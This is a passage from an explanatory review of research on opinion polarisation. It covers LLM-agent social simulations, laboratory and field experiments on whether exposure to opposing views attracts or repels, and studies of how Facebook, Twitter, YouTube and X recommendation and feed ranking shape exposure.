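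Adding more agents would not remove a bias in the language model they all share. In the same study, the choice of model explained only 9% of the variation in how consensus changed, but this was more than any other single setting. Without further training on social-media posts, Qwen2.5-7B agents gave almost the same answers despite having different personas. Neighbouring agents agreed 96% of the time, compared with 72% after the extra training. Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues point out that this is not an echo chamber, since the agents were nearly unanimous before they interacted. Zuo and colleagues used the same model, and although they assigned their agents different starting beliefs, the model's default opinions may have pulled those beliefs together.

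Several other studies find that agents tend to agree. Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, report that networked agents usually reached consensus, at a speed that the DeGroot model could largely predict from the network. The opinion they settled on depended strongly on the topic and the language model's biases, and hardly at all on the agents' initial opinions. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) fitted the Friedkin-Johnsen model to agents' conversations and found an average openness to others of more than 80% for every language model tested, which is an attachment g below 0.2 in the notation used earlier.

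*DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) provides the best comparison with people. In the study, 2,788 people in the United States held online discussions in groups of four and reported their private opinions on a six-point scale before and after. Language-model agents then received the same people's demographic details, initial opinions and first posts, and continued the discussions. The standard deviation of private opinions fell by 0.10 in the human groups and by 0.34 in groups played by Llama-3.1-8B.

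The agents converged too much partly because they responded too strongly to their partners. In one discussion, a person who distrusted the mainstream news kept that view, while the agent playing the same person said it had changed its mind and moved from one end of the scale to the other. Training the model on other groups' conversations reduced the fall in its private opinions to 0.06, close to the human figure, but it still predicted individual changes imperfectly.

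This bias makes the polarisation in *Decoding Echo Chambers* harder to interpret. GPT-4o-mini agents moved apart even when they saw random neighbours, although agents that agree too readily might be expected to understate division. Reminding the agents of their own past opinions accounts for part of this separation. The rest may come from how the model handles the topic or the reporting scale, which a test like that of Chuang and colleagues could examine.

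### Prompts and validation

Small changes in wording or rules can also affect whether a recommender appears to have an effect. In another experiment with Qwen3.5-4B, Sarangi and colleagues compared a chronological feed with one based on a Twitter recommendation model. With a limit of 12 actions per session, the agents were about equally active under both. With a limit of 20, they took 16.9 actions with the recommender and 15.6 without it. When prompted to behave realistically and reason before acting, they took about two actions under either feed.

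Researchers can adjust prompts until a simulation looks plausible, so the result needs an independent check. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) reviewed 21 studies and found that most compared agents' average behaviour with human data. Fewer compared how much behaviour varied, and those that did usually found less variation among agents than among people. Omitting that comparison is a serious problem for research on polarisation, because a simulation can match the average opinion exactly and still get the variance wrong. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) adds that many studies present a few selected runs and rarely measure how much results vary between runs.

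A stronger check is to compare a simulation with an experiment on people, as Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) did for one intervention in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*. They ran 13,835 GPT-4o-mini agents on feeds of real tweets and found that adding verified news had an effect in the same direction as in an earlier human experiment, and similar in size relative to the amount of news added. Moving two news posts to the top of the feed raised news from 1% to 41% of the agents' actions, but no human result was available to test that figure. The agents read all 40 posts at once, so the model's sensitivity to text order could have inflated the increase.

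That comparison concerns engagement with news, not opinions. Chuang and colleagues measured opinions, but their small, separate groups cannot show whether a network segregates or echo chambers form. To test whether language-model agents can simulate these processes, researchers would need to track the same people's opinions, links and feeds over a long period. The simulations described here also mostly use small or older models, and their results may not carry over to current ones.

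## Experiments on whether exposure pulls opinions together or apart

In any of these simulations, a recommender's effect depends on how people respond to opposing views. Mixing the camps reduces division if people move towards the views they meet, but can deepen it if they move away. Platform executives have disagreed about this. In *Should we burst our filter bubbles?*, a 2024 interview from the Institute for Advanced Study in Toulouse, the sociologist Marijn Keijzer recalls that Jack Dorsey, then head of Twitter, wanted his company to stop contributing to filter bubbles, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that showing people an article from the opposing side can "actually deepen polarization".

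### Attraction, reinforcement and repulsion

Mäs and Bischofberger showed in 2015 that models with different influence rules make opposite predictions about how personalisation affects polarisation. Keijzer and Mäs (2022), in *The complex link between filter bubbles and opinion polarization*, explain why. In reinforcement models, people who lean the same way make each other more extreme, so a feed of like-minded users increases polarisation. In rejection models, people move away from views very distant from their own (an effect also called repulsion, negative influence or backfire), so the same feed reduces polarisation by keeping those views out of sight. It also connects the most extreme users with slightly less extreme ones, who gradually moderate their views.

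Keijzer, Mäs and Flache (2024), in *Polarization on Social Media*, use one formula for both attraction and repulsion. Opinions run from 0 to 1, and person i responds to the opinion of person j:

new oᵢ = oᵢ + α·(1 − γ·|oⱼ − oᵢ|)·(oⱼ − oᵢ)

Here α is the persuasiveness of the message, and γ determines how quickly its influence weakens as the gap between the two opinions grows. When γ is 0, people always move the same fraction of the way towards the other opinion. When γ is above 1, they move away from it once the gap exceeds 1/γ.

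Suppose two opponents hold opinions of 0.75 and 0.25, and α is 0.2. With γ at 0, each moves a fifth of the way toward the other, to 0.65 and 0.35. With γ at 4, repulsion begins at a gap of 0.25. Their gap is 0.5, so they move apart to 0.85 and 0.15.

This formula cannot produce reinforcement, because two people with the same opinion never change each other's opinion. Keijzer and Mäs explain reinforcement by the exchange of arguments. Suppose a person's opinion is the share of the arguments they know that are in favour. Two allies each know three arguments for and one against, so both are at 0.75. If each tells the other a new argument in favour, both know four for and one against and rise to 0.8. If one of them instead trades arguments with an opponent who knows one for and three against, each learns an argument for the other's side, and their opinions move from 0.75 and 0.25 to 0.6 and 0.4.

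| Rule | Two allies at 0.75 | Opponents at 0.75 and 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Attraction | stay at 0.75 | 0.65 and 0.35 |
| Reinforcement | both move to 0.80 | 0.60 and 0.40 |
| Repulsion | stay at 0.75 | 0.85 and 0.15 |

Biased assimilation, which Dandekar and colleagues analysed mathematically, is another possible source of reinforcement.

Keijzer, Mäs and Flache simulated the first formula with 50 agents, each exposed only to a "bubble" of the agents closest to it in opinion. When bubbles were small, groups formed fairly close together on the opinion scale, and the repulsion threshold hardly mattered unless it was very low. When agents could be exposed to about 80% of the others, a high threshold led to consensus and a low one led to two camps at opposite extremes. Opening up bubbles can therefore end a division or maximise it, depending on the repulsion threshold, which only experiments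 on people can measure.

### Looking for repulsion in the laboratory

*Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts* (Takács, Flache and Mäs, 2016) reports two experiments run at the University of Groningen. In the first, 89 sociology students rated their opinions on 31 issues from 0 to 100. A computer then showed each student another person's opinion on one issue, with no argument or other information about that person, and asked for the student's opinion again. Students repeated this seven to nine times with new people and new issues, for 617 exposures in total.

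The further away the other opinion was, the further students moved towards it. The fitted equation predicts an average shift of about 2 points for a gap of 20, 10 points for a gap of 50 and 17 points for a gap of 80. Adding terms that would have allowed negative shifts, away from the other opinion, at large gaps did not improve the fit. Students moved away mainly when they already nearly agreed with the other person. When a student agrees exactly, any change is a move away, so ordinary inconsistency in answering is enough to produce such shifts.

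Inconsistent answers can also look like attraction. A student whose first answer is near the end of the scale partly by chance will tend to answer closer to the middle the second time, which usually means closer to the other person. This effect could account for some of the apparent attraction and hide weak repulsion, but everyone in the analysis saw somebody's opinion, so there is no comparison group to show how large it is.

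The second experiment tested whether people shift their opinions away from those of someone they dislike. It paired 100 students from all faculties for 850 live exchanges. In the "disliking" condition, students learned whether their partner studied a different subject, had betrayed them in a Prisoner's Dilemma (a game in which each player gains by letting the other down) or had chosen to send them a stigmatising message. After seeing their partner's opinion, students moved away from it in 8.7% of exchanges in this condition and 7.4% in the other, a difference well within what chance could produce. In both conditions, they moved towards it in about a third of exchanges.

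However, the manipulation produced little dislike. On a scale from 0 to 100, students rated their liking for their partners at an average of 56.6 in the disliking condition and 60.2 in the other, so even the "disliked" partners were rated above the midpoint. Takács and colleagues also point out that the students were anonymous, could assume that their partners were fellow students and had no reason to think in terms of opposing groups.

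The results also count against bounded confidence, the rule in many of the simulations that people ignore opinions too far from their own. Under that rule, people should have kept their own opinion more often as the gap between opinions grew. In the second experiment, students kept their opinion about 51% of the time at both medium and large gaps, and 75% at the smallest gaps.

### A month of opposing tweets

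In *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018) tested longer exposure to real political messages. In October 2017 they surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans in the United States who visited Twitter at least three times a week. A week later, they offered a random selection of them $11 to follow a bot for a month, without saying what it would post. The bot reposted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators, media outlets and campaign groups on the opposing side. Participants rated ten policy statements before and after the month, and the researchers combined the ratings into a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative.

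Republicans who received the offer became 0.12 points more conservative on average than those who did not (p = 0.008), a shift of 2% of the scale's length. Democrats became 0.02 points more liberal, which is indistinguishable from no effect. The implied standard errors are about 0.045 and 0.026, so the sizes of the two shifts differ by only about two standard errors. The evidence that Republicans and Democrats respond differently is therefore weaker than one significant and one non-significant result suggest.

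These averages include people who declined to follow the bot. Bail and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.19 points for Republicans who followed it throughout, and 0.60 points for the 53 who correctly answered every weekly question about its tweets. Most of this increase comes from the method, which assumes that the offer affected only the people in the group being considered, and so divides the same overall effect among fewer people when the group is defined more narrowly. Dividing the overall effect of 0.12 by the share who answered everything correctly (53 of 316) gives about 0.7. The larger estimates therefore do not show that closer reading led to larger shifts.

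It is also unclear whether repulsion from opposing opinions was the cause. The bots reposted messages from prominent partisans, who tend to hold more extreme views than ordinary voters, and Republicans may have reacted against elites. Bail and colleagues also could not rule out that participants responded to seeing more political content of any kind, or that Republicans responded to seeing more women and members of ethnic minorities.

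Other experiments suggest that backfire is uncommon. Guess and Coppock (2020) trace the idea to a 1944 book by Lazarsfeld, Berelson and Gaudet, who noticed "several boomerangs" among people who resented what they read or heard. In three survey experiments, Guess and Coppock found no backlash against opposing information. Bail and colleagues note that two studies also failed to reproduce earlier findings that factual corrections backfire. These results make it risky to assume repulsion as a general rule, but they do not rule out a reaction that builds up over a month, because a survey experiment usually involves a single short exposure.

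### Opponents who have something in common

*Reducing opinion polarization* (Balietti, Getoor and colleagues, 2021) tested exposure to opposing views from ordinary people. An algorithm matched participants by how much they had in common outside politics and whether they agreed about government redistribution of wealth. Each participant saw a computer-generated social media profile that highlighted everything they shared with their match, then read their match's short personal essay about redistribution.

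Support for redistribution rose and polarisation fell, among people with mild and strong views and on both sides of politics. Participants who felt close to their match were 86% more likely to move towards the match's view. The researchers could vary what two people had in common but could not assign a feeling of closeness, so some participants may have felt closer to the writer because they found the essay convincing. The general rise in support also suggests that attraction to the match was not the only influence, and perhaps the essays in favour were more persuasive.

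Reading an essay by someone with opposing views greatly reduced participants' feelings of closeness, while reading one by someone who agreed increased them only moderately. Takács and colleagues found a similar pattern in their second experiment. Without the disliking manipulation, predicted liking fell from 68 at complete agreement to about 40 at the greatest disagreement, even though opinions tended to move closer. Contact can therefore reduce disagreement while increasing affective polarisation (dislike of the opposing side).

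Someone who moves slightly towards an opponent's view but likes them less may unfollow them, which prevents any further influence. In simulations by Cinus and colleagues, clustering rose much more when users tended to drop accounts they disagreed with. A model that includes only the change in opinion would leave out this effect. Balietti and colleagues suggest that platforms should encourage political conversation between people who share other interests, since many people prefer to keep politics out of their social networks.

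The experiments may disagree partly because they handled group identity differently. Takács and colleagues hid it, Bail and colleagues used well-known partisans, and Balietti and colleagues emphasised what opponents shared. In *Understanding Online Polarization Through Human-Agent Interaction in a Synthetic LLM-Based Social Network*, 122 people used a simulated network populated by language-model agents. Polarised discussions seemed more emotional to them and made group identity more prominent. Repulsion seems more likely under those conditions, but these effects concern perceptions of the debate and do not show that anyone's opinion moved away.

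### Fitting the rules to data

Flache, Mäs and colleagues (2017), in *Models of Social Influence*, reviewed the competing rules and called for new models based on empirical evidence. Keijzer, Mäs and Flache attempted this by estimating α and γ from people's responses. They recruited 199 politically interested Facebook users in the Netherlands and showed them short arguments about development aid and tax deals with multinationals. Participants marked their opinions on a slider before and after, and marked where they thought each argument stood.

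The estimates from 311 responses were 0.209 for α and 0.259 for α·γ, so repulsion would start at a gap of about 81% of the scale. Someone 0.4 away from an argument would move 0.04 towards it, someone 0.8 away would hardly move, and someone at the opposite end of the scale would move 0.05 away. But a simpler model in which distance made no difference predicted the responses equally well, and the researchers describe the support for repulsion as weak.

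The moral language of an argument had a clearer effect. According to the fitted model, strongly right-wing participants moved away from arguments that appealed to harm and fairness and towards arguments that appealed to loyalty, authority and purity, regardless of how far the argument was from their own opinion. This difference had largely disappeared a week later. The result suggests that signs that a message comes from the other side may repel people more than the size of the disagreement does.

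In a second study, 272 people read short posts written by participants in the first. Their opinions changed no more than those of people who had read nothing on the topic. The study's estimates would put the start of repulsion at about half the scale, but they are too uncertain to distinguish from no influence.

Keijzer, Mäs and Flache put the estimates from the first study into their simulation. Across 10,000 runs, larger bubbles led to less polarisation. The simulated opinions started evenly spread between 0 and 1, so only about 4% of random pairs were more than 81% of the scale apart, the threshold for repelling each other. With the threshold from the second study, about a quarter of pairs would be far enough apart to do so. If the population started as two camps at 0.05 and 0.95, every meeting between the camps would push people apart even with the 81% threshold. The simulation therefore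 supports mixing in a population with many moderates, but not necessarily in one that is already deeply divided. Keijzer, Mäs and Flache acknowledge that the result could change if opinions started more polarised or if people with extreme views spoke more often, as they tend to.

Researchers can also try to infer the influence rule from behaviour on a platform. In *Learning Opinion Dynamics From Social Traces*, Monti, De Francisci Morales and Bonchi (2020) treated users' opinions as hidden and searched for the opinion histories that best explained their visible actions and interactions. When they applied this method to political discussion on Reddit, backfire seemed to play only a small part. The method covers far more interactions than a laboratory experiment can, but it does not measure opinions directly, so the result depends on the model linking opinions to actions.

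*Variational Inference of Parameters in Opinion Dynamics Models* (2024) presents a method for estimating a bounded confidence model with a second threshold, beyond which people's opinions move apart. With thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7, for example, people with opinions of 0.2 and 0.6 ignore each other, while people with opinions of 0.1 and 0.9 move apart. An extended version gives leaders and followers different thresholds.

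Echo chambers make it hard to estimate how far apart two people's opinions must be before contact pushes them further apart. If no two people who interact in the data differ by more than 0.5, any repulsion threshold above 0.5 fits equally well, and the data cannot show what would happen if a platform brought opponents together. *Linking theory and empirics* (2021) addresses a related problem. Its model takes probabilities of opinion change from observed data that personalisation had probably already affected, so it includes a personalisation algorithm. Without one, a researcher may assume that users ignored opposing posts that the feed never showed them.

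### From one exposure to many

The evidence for attraction is strongest when people read a stranger's opinion or argument without strong signs of group identity. Most of this evidence comes from Dutch students and politically interested Dutch Facebook users. In the American discussion groups that Chuang and colleagues studied, the spread of private opinions fell slightly after people talked, which is consistent with attraction. The best evidence for repulsion comes from Republicans who used Twitter often and followed a bot that reposted prominent liberals.

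Reinforcement, in which like-minded people strengthen each other's opinions by exchanging arguments, is harder to judge because these experiments concentrated on opposing views. Keijzer and Mäs report ample evidence that it happens face to face, but they consider it an open question whether it happens online, where posts are often too short to contain much of an argument. This gap is large because reinforcement is the mechanism most likely to make echo chambers harmful.

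In most models, the tenth exposure also works like the first. But if influence weakens quickly enough with repetition, people stop short of an opposing view however often they see it, like Hegselmann and Krause's listener who stopped halfway. Takács and colleagues found that opinions moved much less after a second message than after the first, which suggests that influence weakens.

The effect of a single message may also change with time. Keijzer, Mäs and Flache surveyed 62 participants from their first study again a week later, and the estimated effect of the arguments had, if anything, grown. The sample was small and the researchers had not predicted the result, but it suggests that measuring immediately after reading can understate the effect.

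Bail and colleagues' experiment gives the best indication of how repeated exposure affects opinions on a platform. Participants who followed the bot for the whole month received about 700 tweets from the opposing side, and the Republicans among them shifted by an estimated 3% or so of the scale. If every tweet had moved them by even 1% of their distance from it, in a consistent direction, the total shift would have been far larger. Either most tweets had no effect, or some attracted readers while others repelled them and the effects nearly cancelled out. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to record how far each tweet was from the reader's opinion and measure that opinion repeatedly during the month.

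## Observations of real networks and feeds

How people respond to opposing views matters on a platform only if they see such views there. Suppose 80% of the accounts a user follows belong to political allies, and 84% of the posts in their feed come from allies. These figures measure how sorted the user's network and exposure are, respectively. If allies and opponents post equally often, feed ranking accounts for the four-point difference. Algorithms may have added more than that in total, because a people recommender could have suggested many of the allies the user follows. Studies of real platforms often measure only one of these quantities.

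### Sorting on four platforms

*The echo chamber effect on social media* (Cinelli, De Francisci Morales and colleagues, 2021) compared Facebook, Twitter, Reddit and Gab, a lightly moderated site similar to Twitter. It gave each user a leaning between −1 and +1, the average leaning of the content they posted or liked, and plotted this against the average leaning of the user's neighbours. The plot is the field-data counterpart of NCI, which is the correlation between these two quantities, but it also shows whether users form one camp or two.

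| Platform and topic | Users | Source of leaning | Meaning of a link | Users with a known leaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, abortion | 7,401 | News sites in the user's tweets | One user follows the other | 95% |
| Facebook, vaccines | 221,758 | Likes on pro- or anti-vaccine pages | Both commented on the same post | 100% |
| Reddit, Politics forum | 240,455 | News sites in the user's posts | One user replied to the other | 15% |
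| Gab, all topics | 165,162 | News sites in the user's posts | Both commented on the same post | 13% |

On Twitter and Facebook, users' leanings correlated strongly with those of their neighbours, and the communities in the network spanned the full range of leanings. Reddit and Gab each had a single cluster of users, left-leaning on Reddit and right-leaning on Gab.

A single cluster can appear even when users hear only one side. In a forum where everyone agrees, nobody meets an opponent, but opinions vary so little that the correlation is meaningless. Cinelli and colleagues acknowledge that they may have observed Reddit and Gab from inside one echo chamber. Their sampling makes this more likely for Reddit, because they analysed three forums separately: Politics, News and the_donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump. If opponents gather in different forums, a plot of one forum cannot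 show the separation. Gab had almost no left-leaning users, so much of the sorting may have happened when people chose the site.

The Facebook result has a different weakness. A person who visits only anti-vaccine pages gets a leaning of +1 from their likes there and gets neighbours from the same pages' comment sections, so one habit determines both numbers in the plot. The Twitter result is stronger evidence because the leanings come from news links and the network comes from follows.

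Cinelli and colleagues also compared news consumption on Facebook and Reddit, to check that the choice of topics had not caused the contrast. Facebook users again separated by leaning, while on Reddit even those with more extreme leanings mostly interacted with the majority. The links still differed in meaning, since people may reply to someone because they disagree. *Echo Chamber Effect in Rumor Rebuttal Discussions About COVID-19 in China* reports that the type of interaction also mattered on the Chinese platform Weibo, where reposting promoted polarisation and commenting helped to build consensus.

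Cinelli and colleagues simulated a message spreading through each network to see how far the sorting extends beyond immediate neighbours. Each user who received the message could pass it to neighbours, and eventually stopped doing so. On Facebook and Twitter, the users a message reached had on average about the same leaning as its first sender. On Reddit and Gab, their average leaning did not depend on the sender. The simulation used the same links as before, so it extends the finding about the network but does not record what users actually saw.

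Cinelli and colleagues note that Reddit users can adjust their feed algorithm, while Facebook and Twitter users cannot. The data do not show that this explains the difference. The platforms also differ in their users, topics and links, and the Twitter network consists of follows, which feed ranking can affect only indirectly.

### From friends to feeds on Facebook

Exposure is harder for outsiders to study because only the company has a full record of what appears on users' screens. Bakshy, Messing and Adamic (2015), in *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook*, had access to this record because they worked at Facebook. They examined 10.1 million US users who stated a political affiliation on their profiles, and 226,000 news stories shared between July 2014 and January 2015. They scored each story by the average affiliation of the people who shared it, and counted it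 as cross-cutting for a user if it appealed mainly to the other side.

| Stage | Cross-cutting share, liberals | Cross-cutting share, conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by random users | 45% | 40% |
| Shared by friends | 24% | 35% |
| Shown in the feed | about 23% | about 34% |
| Clicked | about 21% | about 30% |

The last two rows are estimates that apply the published effects of ranking and clicking to the shares among friends. Ranking made a cross-cutting story 8% less likely to appear than a like-minded one for liberals, and 5% less likely for conservatives. Among stories that appeared, liberals were 6% less likely to click on a cross-cutting story than on a like-minded one, and conservatives were 17% less likely, after adjustment for position in the feed.

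For liberals, the choice of friends reduces the share by far the most. For conservatives, friends and clicks each reduce it by about four or five points. Bakshy and colleagues conclude that individual choices limit exposure more than algorithms do. If "choices" means clicks alone, their figures support this for conservatives but not for liberals, for whom ranking had a slightly larger effect than clicks.

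User choice and the algorithm are also harder to separate than the stages suggest. Facebook ranked stories partly by which websites a user had clicked on before, and that ranking determined which stories the user could click on next. Facebook also recommends friends, and in a later blog post, *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation' (2023)*, Messing acknowledges that the 2015 conclusion ignored the possible influence of these recommendations.

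### The dispute over Facebook in 2020

González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook*, repeated the comparison for the 2020 US election with aggregated data on 208 million users. They compared the political news that users could have seen, the news that appeared in their feeds and the news they engaged with. Ideological segregation was high at the first stage and increased at each later one. A substantial part of the news had an exclusively conservative audience, and this part contained most of the stories that Meta's fact-checkers had identified as misinformation. No comparable part had an exclusively liberal audience.

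In *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (2023), a letter to *Science*, Messing disputes that feed ranking contributed to the segregation. His objection concerns the unit of analysis. The segregation index is a measure of how conservative the typical audience is for the items conservatives see, minus the same measure for the items liberals see. It is 0 if the two sides see the same items in the same proportions, and 1 if they see none of the same items. Researchers can calculate it for individual stories or for whole websites, and the results can differ for the same feed.

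Suppose the two sides are equally large, and half of the political links available to each side lead to YouTube, where liberals all see one video and conservatives all see another. The other half lead to news sites that only that side reads. The index is 1 when measured by story, because the sides have no stories in common, and 0.5 when measured by website, because they share YouTube. If the ranking then removes half of the YouTube links, the website index rises to 0.67 because the mix of websites has changed, but the story index stays at 1 because each side's news is no more one-sided than before.

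In the Facebook data, segregation by website rose after ranking, while segregation by story did not change meaningfully overall. Messing suggests that links to mixed sites such as YouTube and Reddit may have ranked poorly. He prefers the analysis by story because a website can host material for both sides, a problem that González-Bailón and colleagues also discuss.

González-Bailón and Lazer reply that the overall figure conceals opposite effects. Ranking increased segregation in stories shared by users and pages, but greatly reduced it in stories shared in Facebook groups. It also increased segregation among the users most interested in politics. A separate measure of how far audiences concentrate at the two ideological extremes rose after ranking, whether calculated by story or by website.

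Both sides therefore accept that the effect varied with the source of a story, and they disagree mainly about whether to emphasise the overall figure or its parts. The direction of the effect may also have differed by party. Messing reads the data as showing that ranking exposed both liberals and conservatives to more liberal content, which would make conservatives' feeds more mixed and liberals' feeds less mixed. None of these comparisons covers Facebook's recommendations of friends, pages and groups, which helped determine which stories could be ranked.

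### Twitter before and after "Who to Follow"

Twitter began recommending accounts to follow on 30 July 2010, through a feature called "Who to Follow" that reached all users within about a week. *The Effect of Recommendations on Network Structure* (Su, Sharma and Goel, 2016) compared the four weeks before the launch with the four weeks after. The average number of new links rose 22%, from 7.7 million to 9.5 million a day. Twitter released no other major product at the time, so the recommender probably caused most of this increase.

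The researchers measured the change in all new links rather than relying on clicks on the "Follow" button. Clicks can overstate the recommender's effect, because a user who clicks might have found the account anyway. They can also understate it, because a user who ignores a suggestion may remember the name and follow the account later. Measuring all new links avoids both problems, although it cannot show which individual links the recommender caused.

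Accounts of every size gained followers faster, but the gains were unequal. Accounts with fewer than 10,000 followers grew roughly 15% faster than before, while those with at least 100,000 grew about 50% faster. Su and colleagues explain part of this difference with a theorem about recommenders that suggest friends of friends. In their simplified version, the system starts at a user, moves to a random account that the user follows, and then moves to a random account which that account follows. If links are otherwise random, the probability of arriving at account j is approximately

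dⱼ/|E|

where dⱼ is the number of followers of account j and |E| is the number of links in the whole network. The reason is that the second step amounts to drawing one link at random, and dⱼ of the links lead to account j. An account with a million followers therefore receives about a thousand times as many recommendations as one with a thousand.

Su and colleagues found that, without a recommender, an account with ten times as many followers as another gained fewer than ten times as many new ones. Suppose an account with 100 times the followers of another normally gains 40 times as many new followers. The recommender suggests the larger account 100 times as often, so suggestions that add 15% to the smaller account's growth add 37.5% to the larger one's. Users were also more likely to accept suggestions of popular accounts, which widened the gap further.

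These changes could increase or decrease opinion clustering. The recommender increased the number of closed triads. In simulations by Santos and colleagues, closing triads produced separate circles even though nobody preferred to follow people who agreed with them. But a celebrity with followers in both camps may give them something in common. Su and colleagues did not measure opinions and left the effect on the diversity of information to future work.

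### Following every suggestion

Duskin and colleagues, in *Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms*, tested the same recommender 12 years later with political accounts. They created 20 automated Twitter accounts before the 2022 US midterm elections. Each began by following one Democratic or Republican candidate in one of five close Senate races. The accounts then expanded their networks in two ways:

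- Half of them followed every account that "Who to Follow" suggested on the home page, usually four to six accounts twice a day.
- The other half ignored the suggestions. Twice a day they followed six accounts that their existing contacts had retweeted, favouring those that appeared most often among the latest 200 tweets.

The researchers call the second method "social endorsement". The automated accounts kept following others for three to eight weeks, until each followed about as many accounts as comparable real users did. They never posted, liked or retweeted anything. This avoided spreading false claims during an election, and it also resembles how most users behave, since three quarters of Twitter users produce a median of zero posts a month.

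The recommender led accounts into dense groups whose members often followed each other back, a structure typical of echo chambers. Yet the accounts' networks were less politically homogeneous than networks built from retweets, and less polarised than those of real users who followed the same politicians. The accounts also had fewer opportunities to encounter false or misleading stories about the election than accounts whose networks were built from retweets.

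The recommender would seem to create echo chambers if judged by the density of links alone, but to weaken them if judged by partisanship alone. Both can happen at once because a tightly connected group, such as journalists, may include people from both parties.

The comparison with retweets is a weak test of the recommender's diversity. People mostly retweet their allies, so a network built from retweets is likely to be unusually one-sided. The experiment shows that the recommender sorted accounts less than the retweet-based alternative did, but not that it sorted them less than random suggestions would have.

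The design also leaves out users' choices about whom to follow. These accounts accepted every suggestion and never unfollowed anyone, whereas in the simulations by Cinus and colleagues, clustering rose sharply when users dropped accounts they disagreed with. The recommender also had less information for personalisation than it would have about an established user, because the accounts had no history of likes and no selected interests.

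### Video recommendations

On YouTube, the main concern has been that recommendations lead viewers step by step to more extreme channels. The audits that Duskin and colleagues review disagree about whether this happens. One found that recommendations pushed users into mild political echo chambers and favoured moderately conservative videos. Another found that they directed right-leaning users to increasingly radical content. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, cite later studies in which viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links on other websites. Those viewers may already have been looking for such channels.

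An automated account that always clicks on the next recommendation can show where the algorithm leads, but few people watch this way. A more informative test would start two accounts with the same real person's viewing history, then have one watch what that person actually went on to watch and the other follow only recommendations. If the account that copied the person ended up with more partisan videos, the person's own choices would be the more likely cause. This test would not measure whether the videos change what people believe. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied that in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* and report little change in experiments with nearly 9,000 participants.

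### What engagement ranking selects

Milli and colleagues measured the effect of Twitter's feed ranking beyond that of users' choices of whom to follow. In February 2023, 806 US users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each user followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each one came from.

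In the algorithmic feed, 62% of political tweets expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed. Participants felt worse about the opposing side after reading the political tweets in the algorithmic feed, by 0.17 standard deviations, and slightly better about their own.

However, the algorithmic feed also contained a larger share of tweets from participants' political opponents, at 16% of political tweets compared with 11% in the chronological feed. The share from their own side was almost the same, at 50% and 48%. Any measure of exposure based only on who is speaking would show a small move away from an echo chamber, but would not capture the increase in hostility, which may matter more for affective polarisation.

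For each tweet, participants also said whether they wanted to see more like it. They rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher overall (by 0.06 standard deviations), but its political choices lower (by 0.18). Twitter's internal tests had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform, so it held users' attention with political material they would rather not have seen.

Milli and colleagues constructed a third feed from the same tweets. They scored each of the roughly 20 tweets 1, 0 or −1 according to whether the participant wanted to see such tweets, and kept the top ten. This feed contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement feed, almost entirely because it removed tweets by the other side and tweets hostile to the participant's own side. Hostility towards the other side remained about as common as in the engagement feed. Asking users what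 they want could therefore make a feed both more pleasant and more like-minded.

The trade-off may be smaller on a real platform. The third feed had only about 20 tweets to choose from, half of them selected by the engagement algorithm, so civil tweets from opponents may have been scarce. Many tweets also had the same score. When the researchers broke these ties in favour of non-hostile tweets instead of at random, hostile content fell greatly and exposure to the reader's own side did not increase.

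The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. The ratings also measure immediate reactions to single tweets, and longer experiments are needed to test whether those reactions last.

### Posts that clash with the reader's values

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared feeds with what users say they care about in life. In September and October 2024, the researchers recruited 715 US users of X (formerly Twitter), who reported how important they found 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and personal security. A language model identified the values expressed in posts from the accounts participants followed, and the researchers calculated which values made a post more likely to appear in the algorithmic "For You" feed.

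The study compared each user's ranking of the values with the rankings in the posts. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and −1 means one reverses the other. For all the posts by followed accounts, the average was 0.30, so people tended to follow accounts that shared their values. For the values that the algorithm promoted, the average was −0.15, so among the posts available from followed accounts, the algorithm favoured those that clashed with users' stated values.

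The researchers also recorded what users did in the 24 hours after the feeds were collected.

| Correlation with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the algorithm promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts the user liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts the user reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts the user replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People liked and reposted material that fitted their values, but the posts they replied to fitted much less well. Epstein and colleagues therefore suspect a feedback loop in which users reply to posts that offend them, the algorithm shows them more such posts, and they reply again. Twitter's published code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Democrats may be especially susceptible, because the posts that attracted the most engagement on the platform fitted Republicans' values better.

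The evidence for this explanation is thin. The analysis of personal engagement covers 961 actions by 149 participants, and replies made up 6.8% of engagement, which would be about 65 replies. Epstein and colleagues did not experiment with changing the weight on replies, and they call for a causal test. A second study largely reproduced the main result, but the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive (0.04), so the mismatch is much better established for Democrats.

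An algorithm could also produce a negative correlation without seeking out what each person dislikes. If everyone ranks caring first and the algorithm demotes posts about caring for everyone, the average correlation could be negative without any personalisation. The published results are consistent with some of this, since posts that expressed caring or dependability were less likely to appear, and posts that expressed tradition or conformity to rules were more likely to appear.

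Values also differ from opinions and party. A Democrat who values tolerance might see a political ally's angry post about punishing the other side, which conflicts with the reader's values but agrees with their politics. The finding is therefore compatible with Milli and colleagues' finding that about half of the political tweets in the algorithmic feed came from the reader's own side.

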